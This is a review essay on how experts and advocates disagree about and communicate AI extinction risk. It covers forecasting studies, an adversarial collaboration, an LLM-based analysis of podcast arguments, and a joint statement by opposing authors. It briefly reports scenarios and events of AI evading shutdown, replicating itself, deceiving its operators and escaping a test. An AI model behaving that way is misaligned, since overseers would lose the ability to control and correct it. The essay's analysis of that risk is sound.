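In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests asking experts for more than a probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the firm support for a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, since only two are known to be blank.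 Lohn calls this 4/6 Plausibility, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

An expert who gives extinction a 25% chance might mean that a quarter of the evidence points to it and three-quarters points against it. Or she might mean that 0.1% of what she would need to know points to it, 0.3% points against it, and the other 99.6% is unknown. Both give 25%, since 0.1% is a quarter of the 0.4% that is known, but they call for different responses. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and against it.

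Those are good questions, but the arithmetic built on the answers is less reliable. Lohn shows that two standard ways of combining the same pair of expert opinions give a Plausibility of 4% or 32%, depending on whether disagreement between the experts counts as ignorance. Plausibility is also high for almost anything that people know little about, so a high figure may reflect the state of research more than the danger.

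### Words instead of numbers

Many experts state likelihoods in words because numbers seem too precise, but readers then supply numbers of their own. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

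The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. "Very likely" means a probability of 90 to 100%, "likely" 66 to 100%, "unlikely" 0 to 33%, "very unlikely" 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1%. Its reports use a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, to show how good and how consistent the evidence is, so that readers can tell a well-understood probability of 50% from a guess of 50%.

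Readers do not reliably follow the definitions. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues published an experiment in which 223 people read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. Their answers were consistently too close to 50%, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely than intended and "very unlikely" something more likely. Their interpretations also varied with their politics and views on climate change. A 2014 study found the same bias towards 50% across 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself gave the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

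The climate scale would work less well for extinction. "Very unlikely" covers both the tournament experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, and "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 0.38% and one in a billion. If readers also take such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the writer intends, a sceptic who writes that extinction is "very unlikely" may leave them more worried than she is. Putting the number beside the phrase avoids both problems.

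### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Admitting doubt seems to reduce people's trust less than advocates and officials often fear. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues at Cambridge published five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming, with or without a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came when the uncertainty was expressed in vague words, while a numerical range did little or no harm.

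The kind of uncertainty described can also affect how much people trust scientists. In 2019 Lauren Howe and her colleagues published an experiment in which 1,174 Americans read a prediction about rising sea levels. Adding the best and worst cases to the most likely one raised the share of people with high trust in the scientists by about eight percentage points. The gain disappeared when the message also said that storm surges made the full effects impossible to predict.

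That finding makes it harder to talk honestly about extinction risk. Estimates of sea-level rise have a defensible best and worst case, but the honest range for extinction runs from almost nothing to very high, and nobody can say how much the forecasters have overlooked. Neither study tested a message that admits such deep uncertainty, so how damaging that admission would be remains unknown.

Sounding certain can also damage a speaker's credibility, but only if the speaker turns out to be wrong. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues, participants judged witnesses in imaginary court cases. At first they found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. When both proved to be wrong about a detail, the confident witness lost more credibility, and the hesitant one could end up the more credible of the two. Somebody who is certain that AI will or won't cause extinction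 may never face such a test. Short-term forecasts about AI do get tested. For example, the superforecasters had given the olympiad result a 2.3% chance before it happened.

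## Structured disagreement between opponents

In the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues gave specialists and superforecasters an incentive to share their best arguments, but after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. Either the format was at fault, or the two sides disagreed about something that is hard to settle by argument. Researchers have since tried to find out which by organising the disagreement more carefully.

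### Testing a dispute together

An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design or carry out together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would move them. Usually each side must first describe the other's position fairly. Both also agree in advance which results would count against them, so that neither can explain away a bad result afterwards.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who championed the method, used it near the end of his life in a dispute about money and happiness. In 2010 he and a colleague had reported that people's daily happiness stopped rising once their income passed about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth published data in which it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with a third researcher as mediator, and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people.

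Few collaborations end so neatly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scientists who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. One participant in this last group said the work had shown when each side's intuition held, roughly as the collaboration on money and happiness did.

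Kahneman and Killingsworth could also use data on tens of thousands of people. Nobody has data on extinctions caused by AI, so opponents have to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Ideally, events will answer that question soon.

### Eleven concerned participants and eleven sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first of these concerned participants.

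The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or yearly world output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of people would not count, although many who fear AI would also call that a catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe during the project, partly because they moved some of the probability to a takeover of this kind.

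The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in when forum exchanges turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

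Most of the teaching was for the sceptics. They began by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues do not describe the concerned participants taking a similar course in the sceptics' arguments. The project was therefore a good test of whether the sceptics were merely uninformed, but a weaker test of whether the concerned participants were.

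### Finding and scoring cruxes

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Nearly all concerned events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated how likely each person must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

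Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown, and that catastrophe would then be 28% likely. For her numbers to be consistent, the chance of catastrophe without such an AI must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. Her estimate will therefore rise by 8 points if such an AI appears by 2030, or fall by about 4 if none does.

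The organisers scored each crux by how much its answer should reduce a person's uncertainty, on average. They measured uncertainty about an event of probability p by its entropy, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice starts with an entropy of H(0.20) = 0.2173. Her expected entropy after learning the answer is 0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157) = 0.2128. The difference, 0.0045, is the crux's value of information for her. It is about 2% of her initial entropy, which counted as a high score in this project.

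A crux can be informative to two people without bringing their views closer, so the organisers also measured whether a pair could expect to disagree less once they knew the answer. In an ideal case, Carol thinks extinction is 1% likely and Bob thinks it is 40% likely, but both put it at 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree almost completely.

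The participants found nothing close to that. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The table gives the median forecasts for this crux and four others. The researchers took each median separately, so the figures in a row may not fit together exactly.

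| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Chance of catastrophe if it happens / if not: concerned | Chance of catastrophe if it happens / if not: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
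| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war with each other | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

If evaluators found that AI could survive and spread by itself, the typical sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold. The typical concerned participant's estimate would change little, because that participant already expects AI to develop such abilities sooner or later, and would be somewhat reassured if years passed without them. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026 was the sort of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, but escaping one test does not show that AI can survive and spread by itself.

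AI has since solved problems of the kind described in the row on mathematics, including the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow. The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned participants had. But both groups had said in advance that it would hardly change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so neither can now fairly present it as proof that they were right about that risk.

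For each group, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind among its own peers. The sceptics' peers were superforecasters, and the concerned participants' peers were alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend. Rosenberg and colleagues think such a change would be informative mainly because people would take it as a sign of surprising new evidence. Relying on peers in this way is reasonable, but it works only if somebody in each group responds to the evidence before the others do.

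The cruxes scored so low partly because of arithmetic. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think it more than 10% likely that her estimate will rise above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A sceptic who expects to change her mind very little may therefore be consistent rather than stubborn. The participants also considered events one at a time, so nobody estimated how they would react to several alarming events together, which might change their estimates much more.

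### How far each side moved

During the project, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The debate may have contributed little to even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But the project began just after GPT-4 came out, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI risk. Excluding one sceptic who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The sceptics' mean estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46% even as their median rose. The project had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so the effect of the calls is unknown.

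More explanation might have helped if the participants had misunderstood one another. To check, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups gave much the same case for the sceptics: killing everyone is hard, many things would have to go wrong first, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. They also agreed on most of the case for concern, including the speed of recent progress and the difficulty of alignment.

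The sceptics' version of the case for concern left out the claim that survival, too, requires many things to go right. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the concerned participants' own list began with this claim. The omission matters because it affects who has to prove what. Someone who assumes that humanity will survive asks how an AI could possibly kill everyone, but without that assumption the question becomes what would stop a far more capable AI from doing so.

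The groups agreed on more than their estimates of catastrophe suggest. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned participants an 88% chance, that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people very unhappy. They disagreed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected 2045 to be the year AI displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic expected 2450.

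Not all the sceptics thought the danger was small enough to ignore. One called a 1% risk high. Another participant argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity warrants the same policy response as a 25% chance. If many people in both camps agree, the dispute over the exact figure matters less for policy than its prominence suggests, at least until the figure falls well below 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups also held different views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to other species, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. This group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted until evidence from a real system confirmed them.

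One commenter thought this last difference might come from the subject rather than the people, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, while precedent favours the other side. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. That was a fair point when the study appeared in March 2024, but it is weaker now because those forecasters, like most people, have underestimated AI's progress.

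The team published the study in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, in a paper about the limits of adversarial collaboration. *Why They Disagree* cites it for two conclusions: that months of structured contact produced little agreement, and that the dispute came from people's causal models and forecasts, not from a moral conflict. The first conclusion rests on 22 people, many of whom the funder's staff had recommended or approved. The institute asks whether fewer participants, who worked well together and met in person, would do better. But better conversation alone may not remove the disagreement, because the two groups could already summarise most of each other's arguments, and any single crux they considered for the years to 2030 could explain only about 5 to 10% of it.

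### Comparing arguments that people have already made

An adversarial collaboration needs opponents who will give up weeks of their time. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, who work at business schools, instead looked for the sources of disagreement in what people had already said in public. For the September 2026 revision of *Why They Disagree*, they used nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, from 2018 to March 2026. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions that guests drew about the risks and effects of AI, along with the premises behind each one, usually four to seven. Two models did every task separately, and a third compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

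The models sorted the premises into five types:

- A factual premise describes how things are or have been. Roman Yampolskiy, for example, says that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
- A forecast describes how things will be. Yann LeCun says that superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- A causal premise states what leads to what. LeCun says that gradual progress lets engineers add safeguards as they go.
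- A definitional premise states what a word covers or what something counts as. Yampolskiy says that controlling a superintelligence for ever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine.
- An evaluative premise calls something good or bad. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman says that he prefers real human company to the artificial kind.

Speakers often leave out premises, and 76% of the conclusions needed at least one that was unstated. The models supplied these on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. For example, Yampolskiy's argument depends on the premise that nobody has kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely, which he never stated. Speakers were most likely to leave out their values and definitions, presumably because these seemed obvious to them.

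### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun told Fridman that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that developers can manage them. He expects engineers to build systems as clever as a cat before cleverer ones, and to improve the safeguards at each stage. He compared this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement, without first discovering a general principle of safety. He also said that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them, and that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies.

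Yampolskiy argued that permanent control of a superintelligence is effectively impossible. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, while the system modified itself and hostile people interfered with it. He added that people can recover from mistakes in ordinary computer security but not from an existential catastrophe.

The models found seven places where these arguments conflict. To separate causes from consequences, they asked whether each conflict would disappear if the two men settled one of the others. Four would disappear if they agreed on how gradual progress will be. Among these four are the dispute over whether safeguards can work and the one over whether AI is more like a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine. That left three roots:

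- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (a forecast)
- Could good AI systems make the failures of bad ones recoverable? (a causal question)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a danger that allows no second chance? (a factual question)

Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so the researchers conclude that the men's dispute is not about values. This account is much clearer than what a listener would get from the two interviews, which together last several hours. However, the second and third roots of the dispute may be a single disagreement, because in both LeCun rejects Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance.

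LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions are also less opposed than they look. LeCun says that developers can manage the risk, and Yampolskiy says that nobody can guarantee safety forever. A person could believe both, as most people do about aircraft. The two men would then disagree about how much assurance is enough when the possible loss is total, which is partly a question of values.

### Extinction, jobs and companionship

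The researchers next paired each optimistic conclusion about extinction with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They did the same for jobs and for relationships between people and AI. The table shows the share of root disagreements that fell into each type. The figure in brackets is the share expected if people disagreed about every type of premise equally often.

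| Type of disagreement | Extinction | Jobs | Companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitional | 4% (5%) | 0.2% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

On extinction, pessimists mostly argued that a superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people, or that AI would outpace human oversight. Optimists replied that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks any drive to dominate because engineers, not evolution, design it. The two sides seldom disagreed about the current state of the technology.

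Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs were over forecasts. Both sides know that earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others, but they disagree about whether this will happen again when machines can do mental work. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both told Fridman that AI or automation would eliminate jobs. Altman expected everyone to become richer and new jobs to appear, whereas Dalio expected the gains to go to a few people unless governments intervened. They also differed in values, because Dalio thought a change that benefits people on average can still be an emergency if it harms many of them.

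The debate about companionship differed from the other two. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, said that 80% of conversations with them made users feel better at once. Huberman does not dispute that figure, but he thinks human company is preferable, however good the artificial kind makes people feel. In about three-quarters of the pairs on companionship, the opposing conclusions did not contradict each other at all, compared with 18% of the pairs on extinction. However, the models found only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions about companionship, so chance could explain why values and definitions came up more often than expected.

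If these results are right, the three debates need different remedies. Many of the forecasts about jobs will prove right or wrong in time, and research can narrow some of the causal disputes about extinction. But measuring users' moods won't resolve Kuyda and Huberman's disagreement about whether an artificial friend is a real one.

The five types leave out an important sort of disagreement, which is over what counts as evidence. Marc Andreessen told Fridman that warnings of extinction contain no testable hypothesis and so are not science, while Yudkowsky described a specific way in which an AI might deceive its operators and escape. Their dispute was partly about evidence, as was the sceptics' rejection of long theoretical arguments in 2023. The models classed it as factual, although the researchers' rule for doubtful cases puts disputes over evidence under values. The researchers acknowledge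 that their scheme does not separate disputes over evidence from disputes over facts. People may therefore disagree about standards of evidence more often than the table suggests.

### One podcast, and models that read it

Fridman's podcast suits this method well. The interviews usually last two or three hours, so guests have time to explain themselves, and the same host asks people with opposite views similar questions. But Fridman chooses the guests. Of the 3,215 topic labels the models attached to the conclusions, 209 were for extinction and only 50 for bias and discrimination, so the study can't show much about how AI ethics researchers differ from everyone else. Guests who drew many conclusions also count for more than those who drew few.

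One drawback of covering a long period is that the method may set an optimist from 2019 against a pessimist from 2026, and some of their disagreement may come from what each could have known at the time. In a real conversation, the optimist might have conceded the point.

Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments that the models had extracted for 30 of the guests, and accepted 196 without reservation. They compared the arguments with model-written summaries, not the original transcripts, and they did not check the later step, in which the models decided which arguments conflict. On extinction, both of the models that worked separately had found only about 74% of the conflicts on the final list. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern, which has some support from the 2023 collaboration. Its participants had two months to uncover hidden differences in values,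 and they too disagreed mainly about how the world works and what will happen.

### Eleven points of agreement

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025, and many readers took them as opposites. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own research. Each generation of AI helps build the next, until the systems far surpass their makers, who can no longer be sure of controlling them. In one ending the developers slow down in time, and in the other AI wipes out humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can create an AI with the full range of human abilities in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace of development.

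In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of a joint statement. Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Kokotajlo and a third member of the *AI 2027* team, Eli Lifland, revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the statement that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which sets out eleven points of agreement. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply.

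| What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether a laboratory could build it without long experience of real use |
| 3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing tests | How well high scores predict useful work |
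| 4. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI may still fail at simple tasks then | Whether it will arrive within about a decade or much later |
| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more it could matter |
| 6. Nobody has solved alignment | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems on its own | The *AI 2027* team might allow it later, given proof of safety |
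| 8. Developers should disclose safety measures and face independent audits | Nothing stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow the industry | Nothing stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
| 11. Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves itself would improve rapidly |

Some of this agreement is less substantial than it appears. Given how the authors define strong AGI, the first two points mostly restate their dispute over whether and when it will exist. The fifth sets a minimum that *AI 2027* goes far beyond. The statement also lacks cruxes. The authors promised only to keep working on measures for distinguishing their two futures, and a reader commented to ask what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view.

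The points of agreement about policy are more substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles to prevent an intelligence explosion, but they agree that a secret one would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who fear that AI will escape control, agree that its spread through the economy is generally good. Both sides want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safety for independent researchers who test AI systems. Legislators could act on these proposals without deciding which side is right about the future.

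### Checking the shared predictions

Less than a year after the statement appeared, one of its predictions already looked too cautious. Its authors had all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, such as September's solution to the fluid-flow problem.

The authors could defend the prediction on a strict reading. A proof needs no laboratory and reveals nothing about nature by itself, and a system that solves a problem people have set for it is not wholly independent. They had also called the outcome only probable, and the date they gave is still more than two years away. But few readers in November 2025 would have thought the sentence allowed for such results by the following September.

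Their other forecasts have done better so far. People still do most jobs, as the authors expected. They also thought AI could match or beat experts by 2027 or 2028 on a long list of tests, including ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which created the puzzles, verified that OpenAI's newest model scored 100% in a set-up adapted to it and 70% in the standard one.

The sentence about science also hid a large difference in confidence. The *AI 2027* side wrote that they agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029. Their median dates for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035, and a median of 2030 means even odds that it comes by then. Narayanan and Kapoor thought people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. A joint forecast in words can therefore cover one person who thinks something slightly more likely than not and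 another who is almost certain of it. If each author had attached a probability, readers could have seen the difference and could now judge whose forecast was least accurate.

Agreement between opponents would justify treating a matter as settled if their errors were independent, but it adds little when it rests on shared evidence, as in an information cascade. The statement was written by people who knew the same models and the same test results, and who revised a single text until everyone could accept it. On mathematics, they made the same error as nearly everyone else who had made forecasts, including both groups in the 2023 collaboration.

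Agreement between opponents shows that a claim doesn't depend on assumptions that only one side holds. That is a good reason to take the proposals on audits and disclosure seriously, but the statement represents only two of the camps in the wider debate. No one from the accelerationist camp or the AI ethics movement helped draft it.

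## Rules proposed for advocates, scientists and journalists

Far more people give talks, brief politicians or write news stories about AI than will ever join an adversarial collaboration or negotiate a joint statement. They have to decide which words to use, how much to say and whom to quote, and critics and campaigners have proposed rules for these choices. Some of the rules contradict one another, and most rest on argument or personal experience because hardly anyone has tested them on AI.

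### Two stereotypes and the words that go with them

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue that people should stop sorting everyone who worries about AI into two camps. They call the camps Ethics and Alignment, capitalised to mark them as stereotypes. The stereotypical Ethics member cares about harms such as bias and the mistreatment of workers, traces them to social inequality, thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified, and holds developers responsible for what they build. The stereotypical Alignment member cares about extinction, sees controlling AI as a technical problem, thinks the excitement is justified, and believes competition between companies and countries gives developers only partial control over the outcome.

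Bristow and colleagues think the two groups do differ over how likely AI is to escape human control, and that this contributes to their disputes about urgency, money and good faith. Someone who considers the danger negligible will naturally wonder what a person who keeps talking about it stands to gain. But both groups think technology companies seldom take their responsibilities seriously, and both support many of the same rules. Plenty of people fit neither stereotype, such as those who expect AI to become very powerful and mainly fear that a few companies will own it.

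Familiar terms reinforce stereotypes about people who work on AI risks. People call discrimination and inequality "near term" problems, although neither will end soon, and the phrase can make those who work on them sound short-sighted. "Long term" flatters people who fear a loss of control over AI, and it is inaccurate for those who expect one within ten years. Using "safety" to mean only the prevention of extinction excludes harms such as a wrongful arrest caused by a faulty face match. Using "ethics" to mean work on bias ignores that concern for future generations is also an ethical position. "Misalignment" is a mild word for software that denies someone a job because of her race.

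Bristow and colleagues still use the two labels because they have no better ones. One way to avoid the labels is to name the harm, since a speaker can discuss "wrongful arrest" or "human extinction" without joining a camp.

Three of the five recommendations are mainly for organisations, which should give separate teams responsibility for separate harms, bring people from different fields into shared projects, and let the public take part in decisions. The other two can be followed by individuals, who should test disputed claims where they can, as Hoes and Gilardi later tested the distraction argument, and act as "surprising validators", who speak up when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. For example, an AI ethics researcher might say that some recent progress is real, and a safety researcher might criticise colleagues who dismiss bias.

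The advice about surprising validators has some experimental support. In the nanotechnology study that Kahan and Rejeski described, people's views converged when they saw experts who shared their values on both sides of the debate. A public concession also helps colleagues who had the same doubt and thought they were alone. But the effect probably wears off if a critic attacks her own side often, because people soon see her as a member of the other side and her criticism no longer surprises them.

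Some people reject bridge-building altogether because they think one side is wrong or acts in bad faith. Others would accept it on conditions. For example, some AI ethics researchers want those who warn of extinction to admit that such warnings benefit AI companies, whether or not they are true. Readers can't fully judge these grievances from the paper alone, because Bristow and colleagues provide some of their references only on request to protect individuals.

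### Saying what one believes, or what persuades

Suppose an advocate fears extinction but expects a senator to stop listening if she says so. She may be tempted to talk about terrorists using chatbots instead, since extinction came last of the six themes in the 2025 message test.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks advocates who fear that AI could cause human extinction should say so. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay for MIRI, the research institute where both men work, he calls many advocates cowardly. He gives four reasons for speaking plainly in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* Listeners notice when an argument doesn't quite fit the speaker's concern, and then trust the speaker less. Frank talk is received better than advocates expect. Rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't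 stop anyone from building superintelligence. And there may be too little time to start with easier subjects and work up to extinction.

Candour also lets others correct the speaker. If an advocate whose real concern is superintelligence argues only about bioterrorism, a biologist may show her that chatbots give terrorists little help. She will then move on to another argument, and neither of them will have learned anything about superintelligence.

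People who hide their beliefs also mislead those outside the conversation. Leahy and Gabe wanted companies to stop trying to build human-level AI. In 2023 they complained that many safety researchers privately agreed with them but publicly praised "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to take certain precautions as their models become more capable. As a result, they wrote, people kept telling them that they were in the minority. This resembles an information cascade, because each person's silence made the next person's view look more eccentric.

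The evidence that candour works is weaker than the argument for it. Soares describes a dinner at which a guest cautiously suggested that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. An elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom he and Yudkowsky approached declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. These responses show that some eminent people are ready for a blunt message, but not that it persuades more people than a gentler one would.

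In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of powerful models. Soares had advised its drafters to talk openly about extinction and to demand tougher rules. After the veto, a friend of his among the drafters concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary business regulation, because requirements such as annual reports seemed too mild for a bill meant to prevent extinction. He admits that the veto could not settle their disagreement, since each of them could explain it.

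Later events partly support the friend. In 2025 the same governor signed a milder law, the one Anthropic supported. Its sponsors had asked for less but were still open about what they feared, and the law names a model's escape from its developer's control as one of the catastrophes it is meant to prevent.

A bigger test of candour came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation posts gave an extremely blunt warning and reached a huge audience. Their candour did not prevent a partisan reply, and within a week Trump was calling such warnings a hoax.

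### When tailoring becomes misleading

The case for tailoring a message to its audience starts with the fact that every speaker has to choose what to include. *Fear Mongering & Fact Mongering*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the example of Bjørn Lomborg, a critic of environmental alarm who wanted decisions to rest on facts instead of fear. It notes that he chose facts that weren't frightening, though his critics had plenty of frightening ones. Since speakers can't avoid choosing, doing so with the audience in mind is not dishonest in itself.

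Much of the practical advice concerns word choice. In its guide *How to discuss AI Risks*, the Center for AI Safety tells advocates to start from shared values, listen first, and say "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "alignment". The plain phrase is more informative and does not mislead listeners. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017) went further and proposed that safety researchers say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". The new term sounds less like science fiction, but it excludes intentional harms.

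The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the dilemma in 1989. He owed people the whole truth as a scientist, with all the doubts, but as a citizen he also wanted to reduce a danger, which meant getting attention from reporters who had no room for doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said that everyone had to find their own balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both." His opponents usually left out that last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further, claiming in a physicists' newspaper that Schneider had advised scientists to consider stretching the truth. Schneider never said that, but he did say that scientists "have to" offer scary scenarios and make little mention of doubts, which is easy to read as a recommendation.

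Schneider's rules for scientists are more useful than his famous quotation. He told them to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short statements with longer articles and books that include the caveats. When they give a probability, they should say how much of it rests on measurement and how much on judgement. They should also tell audiences that science can address what might happen and how likely it is, but that deciding what to do about it is a value judgement.

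Scientists and advocates can also feel pressure to understate risks. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, describes a "reverse double ethical bind", in which scientists play down the worst cases because they believe that only hope moves people to act. The Center for AI Safety likewise tells advocates to offer a source of hope. That is harmless if the hope is real, but an advocate who thinks disaster is likely would mislead people by sounding cheerful. Fear that admitting doubt will destroy trust is a poor excuse for overstating or understating risks, since the experiments on uncertainty found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly or not at all.

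Leahy and Gabe propose a strict standard, under which hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false. A reader objected that this stretches the word "lie" and that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, as long as she doesn't conceal her preference for $20.

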